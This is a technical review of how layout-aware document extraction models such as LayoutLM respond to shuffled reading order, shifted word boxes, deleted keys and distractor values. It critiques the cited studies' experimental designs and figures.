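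But overfitting probably explains part of the drop too. When Xue and colleagues moved the company and address to the bottom of the receipt, they kept the words of each value in order, so the decoder had no scrambled values to join. The two scores still fell to 21.6 and 1.7.

A tester can separate the two causes without training anything. The simplest check is to give the decoder the correct label for every word, in shuffled order, and score the output. If perfect labels also produce an F1 of 0 for addresses, no model could have scored higher, and the result is not evidence about the transformer. The tester can also sort the labelled words by the position of their boxes before joining them, and score the model again. Any improvement is the part of the drop caused by the decoder.

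Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the method of joining words into values matters with ordinary OCR output. They ran an OCR system on the FUNSD and CORD images and relabelled the values by hand. In the OCR order, 95.7% of the FUNSD values and 92.1% of the CORD values were still unbroken runs of words. In one of the broken values, "(Qty 1.00)" came between "TOTAL" and "30,000" on a receipt. LayoutLMv3 with BIO tagging had an F1 of 82.7 on the CORD version. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the tags with a classifier that decides, for each pair of words, whether one follows the other within a value. This method does not depend on the input order, and F1 rose to 91.9. On the FUNSD version, where fewer values were broken, it rose only from 78.8 to 80.4.

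They also tried sorting the CORD words with LayoutReader, a model that predicts reading order, before applying BIO tags. This lowered the share of unbroken values from 92.1% to 82.1% and F1 from 82.7 to 70.3. If breaking another 10% of the values lowers F1 by 12 points, a shuffle that breaks nearly all the multi-word values should lower it far more, regardless of what the transformer has learned.

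SROIE is especially exposed to this problem. *Unveiling the Deficiencies of Pre-trained Text-and-Layout Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classifies 24.5% of the values in SROIE as complex, meaning that they span several rows and columns and overlap the area of other values, compared with 6.8% in FUNSD and 2.0% in CORD. Each SROIE receipt has four fields, so about one value per receipt is complex, and most of these are presumably addresses.

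### Retraining on shuffled words

If LayoutLM fails on shuffled pages only because it has never seen any, training on them should help. Xue and colleagues retrained their invoice extractor on words in random order, which raised its F1 on shuffled pages from 55.9 to 58.7. This gain of 2.8 points recovers only about a fifth of the 14.1 points lost to shuffling, and it is close to the margin of error for a test set of 338 invoices.

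The paper does not state whether the test pages were shuffled in this experiment. It implies that they were, because it raises the question of whether such training would save the effort of ensuring a good order at test time. Shuffling the test pages may not matter much, because the 1D positions were random in training and therefore useless. The model should have learned to ignore them, and would then do about equally well on ordered and shuffled pages. LayoutReader, after training only on shuffled pages, had a BLEU score of 0.977 on both ordered and shuffled test pages.

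The 58.7 has two possible explanations. The order could in principle carry information that the boxes lack, because an OCR engine may use ruled lines or shading to decide which words belong together, and the boxes show neither. In that case, a user has to supply a good reading order. Alternatively, the boxes may contain enough information, but this extractor could not learn to recover the order from them. A better model or more training data could then solve the problem.

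The LayoutReader experiments suggest that the boxes contain nearly all the information needed to recover the reading order. Wang and colleagues built the model on LayoutLM and trained it on 400,000 pages to output the words in their true order. A version that received the boxes but not the text scored 0.97 even when the words arrived shuffled, but only 0.13 if all its training pages had been in normal order. A LayoutLM-style network can therefore recover the order from boxes, but only if its training requires it to. The conditions were favourable, though, because the boxes came from digital files and were exact, and the model had far more training data than the extractor, which had 158 invoices.

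More data does not fully solve the problem, according to Wang, Lu and colleagues (2022) in *A Simple yet Effective Learnable Positional Encoding Method*. They fine-tuned extractors on 24,175 invoices and tested them on 643, keeping the text in its original order for every test. In some training runs, they shuffled the blocks of text (typically lines) but kept the words within each block in order. In others, they removed the 1D positions.

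| Position encoding | Original order | Blocks shuffled in training | No 1D positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables, as in LayoutLM | 91.7 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| Continuous encoding | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.3 |

LayoutLM's lookup tables hold a separate vector for each coordinate, so the model has to learn from examples that Y[760] and Y[761] are nearly the same height. The continuous encoding passes each coordinate through sine and cosine waves and a small neural network, which gives nearby coordinates similar vectors from the start. With this encoding, the extractor did no worse when the order was unreliable or absent. At least for these invoices, the 1D positions provided no information that the transformer could not learn from the boxes.

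The amount of training data still matters. On FUNSD, which has only 149 training forms, removing the 1D positions lowered F1 from 78.0 to 49.1 with lookup tables and from 82.0 to 74.6 with the continuous encoding. Xue and colleagues used lookup tables and had about as few training documents, so their poor result is unsurprising. The evidence suggests that their extractor failed to learn the order from the boxes, but it does not support the broader claim that invoices are unreadable without a given order. They conclude more cautiously that the reading order is a very important feature, and leave open how to use it without overfitting.

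### How real ordering errors compare

*Text Reading Order in Uncontrolled Conditions by Sparse Graph Segmentation* (Wang, Fujii and Bissacco, 2023) reports that most commercial OCR systems sort text by one of two fixed patterns, either down the columns or across the rows. Errors occur when the pattern doesn't suit the page, but real OCR engines do not return words in random order, and the order within a single paragraph is mostly right.

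*Columns and tables.* Reading down the columns separates the keys on the toy invoice from their values, as a global shuffle does, but it leaves a value such as "Acme Ltd" intact. *LAPDoc* (Lamott, Weweler and colleagues, 2024) found that Microsoft's OCR tends to read tables column by column because the gaps between rows are usually smaller than the gaps between columns. *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction* (2023), which covers invoices, describes line-by-line order as crucial for separating the items in a table. In one example from *The Character Error Vector* (2026), a text region mistakenly covered several columns, and PaddleOCR returned the right words in an order that made the result unusable.

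*Rotation and perspective.* A slight tilt can swap a key and its value or mix two adjacent lines, much like Neighbor Shuffle. Larger angles cause more damage. *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026), a benchmark of rephotographed documents, reports severe sequence errors on skewed pages for systems that sort by horizontal and vertical position. In Nakada and Tanaka's experiments, quantities on tilted receipts moved away from their lines. Accuracy recovered when the receipt was at 0 or 90 degrees, even with perspective distortion, so they expect correcting the rotation alone to usually be enough.

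An OCR engine may misplace a whole block of text, such as the payment terms or a footer, without disturbing the words around the values. Non-neighbor Shuffle is the closest match to this error, although it also scrambles the words inside the block, which real engines seldom do.

A random shuffle disrupts word order far more than OCR did in these studies. Wang, Fujii and Bissacco counted how many words a program would have to delete or insert to turn the engine's order into the correct one. On their English test images, sorting everything by columns required about 0.15 operations per word. A random shuffle of 200 different words would require about 1.8, because only around 24 words could stay in place while the rest were removed and reinserted. Such a shuffle would also keep a two-word value together and in order only 0.5% of the time, whereas more than 90% of the values stayed unbroken in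 the OCR output that Zhang and colleagues examined.

*FocalOrder* (2026) found that three systems that predict reading order all made most of their errors in the middle of documents and few at the beginning or end, where the format is more predictable. If receipts follow the same pattern, the company and address at the top are among the values least at risk in practice, yet they are the two whose scores Global Shuffle reduces to zero.

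A global shuffle therefore shows whether an extractor depends on the reading order, but a drop of 14 points does not mean that a company will lose 14 points when it changes OCR engines. The real loss will usually be smaller, although an order that consistently pairs amounts with the wrong keys could mislead an extractor more than a random one.

To forecast performance, a tester should use errors like those made by the OCR engine being used. One option is to keep the words and their boxes but re-sort them by column. Lamott and colleagues did something similar with a program that imitates the order of Microsoft's OCR, and they also tested a random shuffle. Another option is to swap nearby blocks, as Wang, Lu and colleagues did when training on invoices. With lookup tables, this lowered F1 by only 1.3 points, compared with 4.6 for shuffling all the blocks. The layout models BROS and LayoutMask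 have also been tested this way, BROS with permuted benchmarks and LayoutMask with segment swaps.

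## Moving and resizing word boxes

LayoutLM and its successors take box coordinates as input, so even a small error in a box changes what the model receives. Two sets of tests moved the boxes without changing the words or their order. Large random shifts on invoices did not lower LayoutLM's score, but much smaller shifts on forms lowered the score of the later model LayoutLMv3 by 8 to 13 points. The difference is probably mostly because each box enclosed a single word on the invoices and a whole line on the forms.

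### Random changes on invoices

Xue and colleagues change the boxes in three ways:

- *Center Shift* keeps the size of a box and moves its centre. The sideways move is a random multiple of the box's width, and the vertical move is a random multiple of its height. The multiples come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 0.5.
- *Box Stretch* changes the four edges of the box at random in a similar way, with a spread of 0.1, so the box becomes slightly too large, too small or off-centre.
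- *Margin Pad* adds white margins on all four sides of the page, each of a random size up to 0.3 of the page. Coordinates are relative to the page, so every word moves and the printed area shrinks.

They report these exact-match scores for LayoutLM on the 338 test invoices:

| Change | F1 | Difference from the clean score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | – |
| Center Shift | 70.3 | +0.3 |
| Box Stretch | 69.1 | −0.9 |
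| Margin Pad | 68.9 | −1.1 |

The largest drop is 1.1 points, which could easily be noise on a test set of this size. Xue and colleagues conclude that the model tolerates "slight box jittering", but the shifts in Center Shift are far from slight. For a box that moves sideways by a fraction *f* of its width, the overlap formula given earlier for "Total" becomes

IoU = (1 − *f*) / (1 + *f*)

Moving a box sideways by half its width gives an IoU of 0.33 with its old position, and also moving it vertically by half its height lowers the IoU to 0.14. If 0.5 is the standard deviation of the multiples of width and height, about a third of the boxes move sideways by more than half their width. Assuming the sideways and vertical moves are independent, only about 8% of the boxes would then keep an IoU of at least 0.6. If 0.5 is the variance, the shifts are about 40% larger.

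These shifts do little harm, probably because words are small compared with the distances between them. On the toy invoice, the box of "Total" is 25 units high, so its vertical shift has a standard deviation of half that, about 12 units. The word would have to move 60 units, nearly five standard deviations, to reach the height of "Tax". After almost any shift, "107.00" is still the amount vertically closest to "Total". A densely printed invoice leaves less room for shifts. If its lines are 1.5 box heights apart, a shift of half a box height moves a word a third of the way to the next line.

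The result probably means that LayoutLM needs only the approximate position of each word, at least while the text and the reading order are intact. It still seems to use the boxes, since it scored 8.9 points higher than RoBERTa on the same invoices, and its score fell less than those of the text-only models when the words were in random order.

Margin Pad moves the boxes further but preserves their arrangement. With margins of 0.3 on every side, a coordinate *x* becomes (*x* + 300) / 1.6. The top edge of "Total" moves from 760 to 662.5, and the new box doesn't overlap the old one. The top edge of "107.00" also moves to 662.5, so the two words still share a line. An extractor that memorised the absolute position of the total would fail, but LayoutLM lost only 1.1 points.

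Tilting a page is different because it breaks up the lines. On an A4 page, a counterclockwise tilt of about 9 degrees would raise "107.00" to the height of "Tax". In Nakada and Tanaka's experiments with a model that reads the image directly, counterclockwise tilts lowered scores severely and clockwise tilts only moderately.

### Shifts within an overlap limit

Nguyen Tien and Le instead limit each move by a minimum IoU. Their main experiments use LayoutLMv3 on FUNSD, CORD, SROIE and DocVQA, a collection of questions about document images. They test boxes around single words and boxes around lines, which they make by merging word boxes. In a random test, they move each box in one of four directions or rescale it slightly, and average the results over five random seeds.

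They also search for the most harmful positions. Gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the model's error, are the usual tool for this. However, LayoutLMv3 looks up its coordinates in a table, and a table lookup has no gradient. Nguyen Tien and Le therefore train a small network, the box predictor, to reconstruct each box from the model's internal vectors. The search then works as follows:

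1. Change the vectors slightly in the direction that increases the extraction error.
2. Use the box predictor to turn the changed vectors back into boxes.
3. Pull any box that has moved too far back to the IoU limit.
4. Repeat this ten times, and keep the permitted version with the largest error.

The quantity that the search maximises is

task loss − λ (1 − IoU)

where λ is a positive weight that penalises large movements. The method is a form of projected gradient descent, a standard way to find worst-case inputs.

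The table shows the drops for LayoutLMv3 with line boxes and a minimum IoU of 0.6. The first number in each cell is for random shifts and the second is for optimised ones. Drops are in F1 points, except for DocVQA, which is scored by how closely the spelling of an answer matches the correct one.

| Change | FUNSD | SROIE | CORD | DocVQA (random only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 7.94 / 13.32 | 0.46 / 5.59 | 1.28 / 4.77 | 0.10 |
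| Boxes and their pixels | 16.24 / 13.24 | 0.29 / 6.34 | 3.14 / 4.99 | 0.01 |
| Boxes, pixels and an image effect such as blur | 17.80 / 14.38 | 0.39 / 6.40 | 3.14 / 5.24 | 0.08 |
| Text | 7.31 / – | 20.78 / – | 7.13 / – | 34.50 |
| Boxes and text | 16.55 / 22.78 | 23.02 / 26.12 | 11.67 / 11.80 | 35.75 |
| Boxes, pixels and text | 28.91 / 29.18 | 23.42 / 28.18 | 13.23 / 18.37 | 35.42 |

Randomly shifting the word boxes affects results on FUNSD but hardly at all on receipts. In the combined tests, replacing characters causes most of the damage on SROIE and DocVQA. A separate text test, which adds accent marks to characters instead of replacing them, does even more harm, lowering scores by 16.75 points on FUNSD and 22.35 on CORD. Nguyen Tien and Le do not report the clean F1 scores, so readers cannot tell what share of its correct answers the model lost.

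Tighter limits reduce the damage, though not evenly:

| Minimum IoU | Largest sideways shift, as a share of box width | FUNSD, random / optimised | CORD, random / optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.54 / 6.50 | 0.15 / 0.51 |
| 0.75 | 14% | 2.94 / 6.60 | 0.22 / 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 25% | 7.94 / 13.32 | 1.28 / 4.77 |

On FUNSD, the optimised shifts do almost the same damage at an IoU limit of 0.9 as at 0.75, although the looser limit allows nearly three times the movement. Nguyen Tien and Le present the 6.5-point drop at 0.9 as evidence that the search finds harmful positions even in a tight space. Errors in the box predictor may be a simpler explanation. Its reconstructions of the FUNSD line boxes have an average IoU of 0.89 with the true boxes, so its errors are about as large as the tightest limit allows. If the altered boxes contain these errors, some of the drop may not come from the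 search. On CORD, where the predictor's average IoU is 0.95, the drop at the tightest limit is only 0.51 points. Giving the extractor the predictor's boxes without any search would show how much of the drop comes from the predictor, but the paper reports no such control.

The paper's tables do not fully support its claim that optimised shifts do more harm than random ones in every model. When the pixels move with the boxes on FUNSD, random shifts lower the score by 16.24 points and optimised ones by 13.24, and random shifts still do more harm when an image effect is added. A complete search would find shifts at least as harmful as the random ones under the same limit, because it could choose those same shifts. The optimised figures are therefore not true worst cases. The search may miss harmful positions because it works only on the boxes and does not account for how the image changes when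 the pixels move.

### One word per box or several

Center Shift moved most boxes much further than an IoU limit of 0.6 allows, yet it did no measurable harm. Those boxes each held one word, and the drops in the tables above are for line boxes. Nguyen Tien and Le do not publish the word-level drops directly, but they report how much larger the line-level drops are on FUNSD. Subtracting these gaps gives the word-level drops (again random, then optimised):

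| Change | Line boxes | Word boxes, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 7.94 / 13.32 | 0.34 / 1.34 |
| Boxes and their pixels | 16.24 / 13.24 | 0.63 / 1.47 |
| Boxes, pixels and an image effect | 17.80 / 14.38 | 1.87 / 1.09 |
| Text | 7.31 / – | 7.22 / – |
| Boxes and text | 16.55 / 22.78 | 7.99 / 9.74 |
| Boxes, pixels and text | 28.91 / 29.18 | 7.54 / 15.74 |

Moving word boxes lowers LayoutLMv3's score by about a third of a point when the shifts are random and by 1.3 points when they are optimised. With only 50 test forms, neither drop is clearly different from zero. The two studies' results for word boxes are therefore consistent, and most of the harm on FUNSD seems to come from moving boxes that several words share. Changing only the text lowers the score by about the same amount with both kinds of boxes, as expected, which makes the subtraction more credible.

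One likely reason is that an IoU limit is relative to the size of the box. A limit of 0.6 lets the word "Total" move 20 units sideways, but it lets a line 400 units wide move 100 units, along with all its words. On a form with narrow columns, that could put an answer under the wrong heading. Errors in separate word boxes are also partly independent, so the neighbouring words still indicate roughly where a line is. When the whole line moves, all its words indicate the same wrong position.

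The differences between datasets fit this explanation fairly well. In the test sets, a line box holds an average of 3.8 words on FUNSD, 2.1 on SROIE and 1.8 on CORD. FUNSD also has by far the largest drops from box shifts. But the explanation is still an inference, because the invoice and form studies also used different models, documents and scoring rules. A direct test would move word boxes and line boxes by the same number of page units in the same extractor.

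Models give neighbouring words a shared box because it usually raises their scores. *LayoutMask* (2023) found that segment boxes gave better results than word boxes on FUNSD, CORD and SROIE. However, the gain depends on who drew the segments, and the usual FUNSD experiments take them from the human annotators. Nguyen Tien and Le's line boxes are probably much the same as the annotators' segments, since Nguyen Tien and Le count 2,270 lines in the test forms and Jaume and colleagues annotated 2,332 groups of words.

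An OCR engine has no access to the annotators' groups. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReLayout*, replaced the official annotations with the output of Microsoft's OCR, then retrained and retested four models. These are their word-level F1 scores:

| Model | Boxes | FUNSD, official | FUNSD, OCR | CORD, official | CORD, OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv2 | Word | 82.76 | 80.13 | 94.95 | 93.78 |
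| ReLayout | Word | 84.64 | 83.13 | 96.82 | 96.23 |
| LayoutLMv3 | Segment | 90.29 | 81.46 | 96.56 | 94.37 |
| LayoutMask | Segment | 92.91 | 73.61 | 96.99 | 82.33 |

On FUNSD, LayoutLMv3's lead over LayoutLMv2 shrinks from 7.5 points to 1.3. Replacing only the segments gave LayoutLMv3 almost the same score, 81.61, so they account for nearly all of its loss. The drops on CORD are smaller, possibly because most items on a receipt fit on one line, so the OCR engine and the annotators group the words similarly. The models were trained on the OCR segments, so unfamiliar input cannot explain the losses. The annotators' groups contain useful information that the OCR segments lack, partly because groups on FUNSD often match the answers.

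A tester therefore needs to know which kind of boxes an extractor will receive in deployment. Shifting word boxes is a poor test of a model that will receive line boxes, and scores measured with annotated segments may be too high to serve as the clean baseline.

### Differences between models

Nguyen Tien and Le also applied the changes to three other models that use text, boxes and the page image. They reused the positions that were most harmful to LayoutLMv3 instead of running a new search for each model.

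| Model | Boxes | FUNSD, boxes moved | FUNSD, boxes, pixels and text | CORD, boxes moved | CORD, boxes, pixels and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv2 | Line | 18.72 / 20.21 | 40.82 / 55.54 | 6.42 / 6.70 | 34.57 / 40.26 |
| LayoutLMv3 | Line | 7.94 / 13.32 | 28.91 / 29.18 | 1.28 / 4.77 | 13.23 / 18.37 |
| ERNIE-Layout | Line | 5.03 / 7.50 | 4.51 / 6.72 | 2.16 / 3.00 | 3.10 / 3.33 |
| GeoLayoutLM | Word | 1.14 / 0.87 | 49.08 / 53.56 | 0.04 / 0.58 | 10.44 / 12.75 |

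When line boxes on FUNSD are shifted randomly, LayoutLMv2 loses nearly four times as much as ERNIE-Layout. LayoutLMv2 also has the largest drop in the paper, 55.54 points, although the introduction gives the maximum as 29.18, which is LayoutLMv3's figure. GeoLayoutLM appears very robust when only the boxes move, but this may be because it uses word boxes. It is the only model in this comparison that does, and LayoutLMv3 also loses very little when tested with word boxes. When the pixels and text change too, GeoLayoutLM still loses about 50 F1 points on FUNSD.

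On FUNSD, ERNIE-Layout loses less performance when the boxes, pixels and text all change than when only the boxes change. The paper does not explain this odd result, so the claim that ERNIE-Layout is the most robust model needs confirmation.

The language models' scores changed little. Nguyen Tien and Le gave altered text and boxes to LayTextLLM, two sizes of Llama 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, none of which received the page image. With positions optimised against LayoutLMv3, the models lost 0.8 to 3.4 points on FUNSD and 0.9 to 7.9 on SROIE; GPT-4.1 mini lost 3.4 and 6.8. With random shifts, three of the eight scores rose slightly. LayoutLMv3 itself lost 29.2 and 28.2 points under the same combined change, though the paper describes the results for the language models as strong transfer. Because the text changed along with the boxes, the drops can't be attributed to the boxes alone.

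### Box errors in real OCR output

Recent OCR systems often place boxes well, at least on clean pages. In *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents*, Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues (2026) graded the line boxes of five systems by eye on 48 pages, including receipts, forms and faxes. They graded a page "good" if the boxes were tight, correctly placed and covered almost all the text. Google Document AI got this grade on 47 pages, the open system Surya on 46, and Tesseract on only 24. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a general model that reads images, located the text on 47 pages but got a "good" grade on only 28, often because it drew one box around a whole paragraph or a table cell with several lines.

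Grouping errors are also common among dedicated text detectors. In *Text Detection Forgot About Document OCR*, Olejniczak and Šulc (2022) examined several detectors' output on forms and receipts. The main errors were splitting long pieces of text such as e-mail addresses, merging neighbouring words in dense areas, and missing short items such as single digits. Engines also follow different conventions for dividing text into boxes. For example, Google Document AI gives brackets their own boxes, which breaks "name(s)" into several pieces.

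Such differences make it hard to set a realistic IoU limit. When Jaume and colleagues ran Google Vision on the FUNSD test forms in 2019, only 62% of the annotated words had a matching box with an IoU of at least 0.5. The other 38% may include missed words and words split in two, as well as slightly misplaced boxes.

OCR lines that join unrelated text can cause wrong extractions. *LMDX* (2023) describes a method that gives a language model the text of each OCR line and the coordinates of its centre. Wrongly joined lines were a very common source of error. In one case, the OCR engine put two table columns on the same line, and the model included text from the "Channel" column in the value from the "Description" column.

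Later studies suggest some tolerance of small box errors in tasks other than field extraction. *Leveraging Contrastive Learning for a Similarity-Guided Tampered Document Data Generation Pipeline* (2026) uses OCR boxes to create training images for a detector of forged documents. Moving each edge of the boxes by up to 3 pixels lowered the detector's F1 by 0.7 points. In *Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding*, El Hachem, Nassar and colleagues (2026) tested a model that converts pages into structured text, giving it a list of page regions along with the image. Its F1 stayed between 84.6 and 85.6 whether the regions were in reading order, in random order or partly missing. However, they did not move any coordinates, and the model still received the whole page image.

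Some developers randomly move or resize word boxes during training. The survey *Beyond Human Annotation* (2026) describes one system that adds random noise to the box coordinates to imitate loose boxes, and another method that multiplies the distances between words by a random factor.

Tests of an extractor that uses segment boxes should include merges and splits as well as shifts. On the toy invoice, an engine might draw one box around "Invoice No. 4711". The value's box would then grow from 80 units wide to 600, giving an IoU of 0.13 with the original box, and the key and value would have identical coordinates. Splitting the segment "Acme Ltd" would shrink the box for "Acme" from 180 units wide to 110, giving an IoU of 0.61. A split can therefore fall just within the 0.6 limit, while a merge goes far beyond it. Both changes can be made to clean data without altering the words or their reading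 order, so any drop in F1 comes from the boxes.

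## Removing or altering keys and other background words

An extractor finds a value partly from the words around it, especially its key. Xue and colleagues changed the background words of their test invoices in six ways, and deleting the keys lowered LayoutLM's F1 the most, from 70.0 to 59.1. Part of that drop was probably unavoidable, because a value without its key can be ambiguous even to a person. Scattering unrelated dates and amounts over the page lowered F1 by only 3.1 points, but it better tests whether an extractor guesses from the form of a value.

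### The six changes

Three of the changes delete words together with their boxes. BG Drop deletes random background words, Neighbor BG Drop deletes background words near values, and Key Drop deletes the keys. The other three alter each background word with a probability of 0.1. BG Typo adds a typo, BG Synonyms substitutes a synonym, and BG Adversarial substitutes a distractor, which is a random date, number or amount of money. BG Adversarial does not alter the neighbours of values, so the keys close to them stay unchanged.

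The toy invoice needs a footer to illustrate distractors, since all its background words are next to values.

| Change | Word sequence |
|---|---|
| None | Acme Ltd Invoice No. 4711 Date 03/02/21 Tax 7.00 Total 107.00 Thank you for your business |
| "Total" deleted | Acme Ltd Invoice No. 4711 Date 03/02/21 Tax 7.00 107.00 Thank you for your business |
| Second date | Acme Ltd Invoice No. 4711 Date 03/02/21 Tax 7.00 Total 107.00 Thank you for your 11/19/08 |

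Without "Total", the value "107.00" is still the largest amount, the lowest on the page and the last in the reading order. Its 1D position changes from 11 to 10, so deleting a word also changes the reading order slightly. Key Drop would also remove "Invoice No.", "Date" and "Tax". In the last row, "Date" is still beside the real date and no key is near the new one, so an extractor that uses keys should ignore the new date.

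### Which words matter most

| Change | LayoutLM precision | LayoutLM recall | LayoutLM F1 | BERT F1 | RoBERTa F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 69.3 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 61.1 |
| BG Drop | 69.8 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 56.9 | 61.0 |
| Neighbor BG Drop | 67.6 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 46.7 | 53.5 |
| Key Drop | 62.8 | 56.4 | 59.1 | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| BG Typo | 69.6 | 66.9 | 68.1 | 54.7 | 59.8 |
| BG Synonyms | 70.4 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
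| BG Adversarial | 66.2 | 67.7 | 66.9 | 49.7 | 55.5 |

When both delete the same number of words, neighbour deletion lowers LayoutLM's score by 6.4 points more than random deletion does. Key Drop removes fewer than half as many words as neighbour deletion but lowers the score at least two and a half times as much per word.

Neighbour deletion harms LayoutLM slightly less than Key Drop does, perhaps because it misses some keys printed above their values. If it removed every key, it should do at least as much harm. But the difference is only 2.2 points, and neighbour deletion harms BERT more than Key Drop does.

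Damaged keys could also account for most of the loss from random deletion and typos. Random deletion removes 13% of one-word keys and at least one word from 24% of two-word keys. Deleting all the keys lowers LayoutLM's recall by 12.9 points. If a damaged key did as much harm as a missing one, random deletion would lower recall by 1.7 to 3.1 points, and the actual loss was 3.1. The same estimate for typos is 1.3 to 2.5 points, and the actual loss was 2.4. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that most other words on an invoice contribute little to recall.

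### Blanks and wrong answers

As with Global Shuffle, precision and recall give approximate counts of correct and wrong answers. LayoutLM's clean scores, for example, imply 69.3 correct and 28.4 wrong answers per 100 values.

| Change | Correct answers per 100 values | Wrong answers per 100 values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 28 |
| Neighbor BG Drop | 57 | 27 |
| Key Drop | 56 | 33 |
| BG Adversarial | 68 | 35 |

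After neighbour deletion, LayoutLM gives 12 fewer correct answers but no more wrong ones, so it mostly leaves the affected fields blank. Key Drop also mainly lowers recall, but it adds about five wrong answers, possibly because the extractor uses similar labels elsewhere on the page once the right key is gone. *VRDU* (2022), a benchmark of business documents, describes an error of this kind, in which the extractor FormNet returned the invoice number instead of the order number because of the label "Invoice #".

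Distractors have almost the opposite effect. LayoutLM loses fewer than two correct answers and gives about six more wrong ones. Most of the new errors must be in fields that it previously left blank, either because it had missed the value or because the invoice had none. The total rises to about 102 answers per 100 values. Since the extractor returns at most one answer per field, some are probably for fields that the invoice doesn't contain. The low score threshold of 0.1 makes this more likely, because the extractor can return a stray date with a weak score as the due date on an invoice that has none.

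Distractors lower precision more for the text-only models, by 9.7 points for BERT and 7.2 for RoBERTa, compared with 4.7 for LayoutLM. This amounts to about 13 more wrong answers per 100 values for BERT and about nine for RoBERTa. The boxes evidently help LayoutLM reject distractors. It may use them to check whether a date is in line with a suitable key, or it may have learned that invoice dates are rarely at the foot of the page, and only the second method would fail on an unfamiliar layout.

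### What a drop after key deletion means

Designers normally want an extractor to depend on the key. In *Representation Learning for Information Extraction from Form-like Documents*, Majumder, Potti and colleagues (2020) found that about 93% of nearly 8,400 invoice dates had a key containing "date" or "dated". For due dates, 87% of the keys contained "due". Layouts vary much more between vendors than keys do, so an extractor that has learned the usual keys should work well on invoices from new vendors.

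Majumder and colleagues built an extractor on this principle. It first collects every date, number and amount on the page as a candidate, then scores each one using the nearby words and the positions of both. It never receives the candidate's own text, partly because their invoices all predated 2019 and a model might have learned that invoice dates always do. On 595 invoices with layouts absent from the training set, it reached an F1 of 87.8. A version without the positions of the nearby words still reached 84.2. Deleting the keys would remove most of such an extractor's useful input and probably lower its score sharply. An extractor could therefore show a large drop under Key Drop and still perform well on new layouts.

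The drop also includes answers for which the key was the only evidence, such as an invoice number that a person could not tell from the purchase order number without it. It would be more surprising if the extractor missed the invoice date when it is the only date on the page. Xue and colleagues report only averages over the seven fields for this test, so we can't tell how much of their 10.9-point drop comes from each kind of error.

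LayoutLM keeps about 81% of its correct answers without the keys, and these may be more informative than the answers it loses. *Field Extraction from Forms with Unlabeled Data* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested a simple rule that finds the key by matching text and then picks a nearby value of the right data type. The rule scored 44.1 on what appears to be nearly the same test set, 339 invoices from 222 vendors. LayoutLM scores 15 points higher with the keys deleted than this rule does with the keys present, so it must be using other evidence, such as the format of a value, its position or the remaining words. Some of that evidence is legitimate, but a model that finds the right number without its key may simply have learned where on the page that number usually is.

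Exchanging keys avoids the problem of missing evidence. *An Augmentation Strategy for Visually Rich Documents* (Xie, Wendt and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to create training examples. On a pay stub, for example, it replaces the key "Base Salary" with "Overtime" and relabels the amount beside it as overtime pay. In a test, an extractor that still returned the amount as base salary would not be following the key. The new page has to make sense, however. Exchanging "Tax" and "Total" on the toy invoice would not work, because the tax of 107.00 would be larger than the total of 7.00.

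### Distractors as a test of guessing

Adding distractors also leaves the real value's key on the page, so a drop in performance is harder to excuse than one after key deletion. If an extractor returns a random date from the footer as the invoice date, it has probably relied on the data type or the position. Distractors therefore test for guessing by type better than key deletion does, and the modest loss suggests that LayoutLM guesses this way only occasionally.

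The test inserts a fairly demanding number of distractors, about 17 on a page with 174 background words away from the values, but their amounts are less realistic. Xue and colleagues draw amounts at random between 1 and 10,000,000 before inserting a decimal point. Even if the last two digits are cents, about nine in ten would exceed 10,000.00, which is more than many real invoice totals. An extractor that chose the largest amount would nearly always fail, but one that looked for amounts of a typical size might still pass. Drawing the distractors from other invoices in the collection would catch both kinds of extractor.

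The method also removes a tenth of the more distant background words to make room for the distractors. LayoutLM's precision fell by only 1.1 points under random deletion, so the missing words probably explain little of the 4.7-point loss. A control that replaces the same words with ordinary ones would show whether this is correct.

### Why the synonym test is weak

Replacing background words with synonyms has an effect within the noise. LayoutLM loses 0.5 points and RoBERTa 0.7, while BERT gains 0.2. Xue and colleagues conclude that the extractors are "quite robust" to synonyms, but the test could hardly have shown a large effect because it selects only a tenth of the background words for replacement. Even if replacing a key did as much harm as deleting it, LayoutLM's recall would fall by at most about 2.5 points, by the estimate used for typos.

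Like "appointment" for "date", other WordNet synonyms can be poor keys. WordNet lists "account" and "bill" as synonyms for "invoice", but "Account No. 4711" would refer to an account number, not an invoice number. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 words that a WordNet-based attack had replaced in news articles. Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, and 75.4% belonged to a different sense. That attack selects words that mislead a classifier, so its error rate may not apply to random replacement, but Xue and colleagues don't describe any step for choosing the right sense either.

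Real variants are often abbreviations or different business terms. Gao and colleagues' lists include "p.o. #" and "purchase order number" for one field, and "amount due" and "balance due" for another. Such variation can cause an extractor to fail. In another case from *VRDU*, a form used "Station" as the key for the Property field, and FormNet returned nothing, although the value, "WBTW", was common in the training set.

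A stronger test would replace every key with another real key for the same field, preferably one that never occurs in the training documents. Xie and colleagues make such replacements during training, for example changing "Base Salary" to "Base".

### Running the tests on other documents

A program can find most of the keys in documents where only the values are annotated. Gao and colleagues group nearby words into phrases and compare each phrase with a list of common keys, using a string similarity measure that tolerates small spelling differences. They accept a key only if it lies in a zone around the candidate value, which extends left to the edge of the page, up by four times the value's height and down by one times its height. A person should check a sample of the matches, because "Date" can match part of "Due Date", and "Invoice" on its own may be the page's title.

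Xie and colleagues instead use a trained network to estimate which nearby phrases matter most. They exclude words that belong to any value, because otherwise "LLC" at the end of a company name could be mistaken for the key to the address below it. The network should not be the extractor under test, because deleting the words an extractor depends on most will lower its score whether or not they are keys. With only ten training documents, a list written by a person raised F1 on pay stubs by nearly 7 points more than the automatic method did, but the advantage disappeared with 250 documents.

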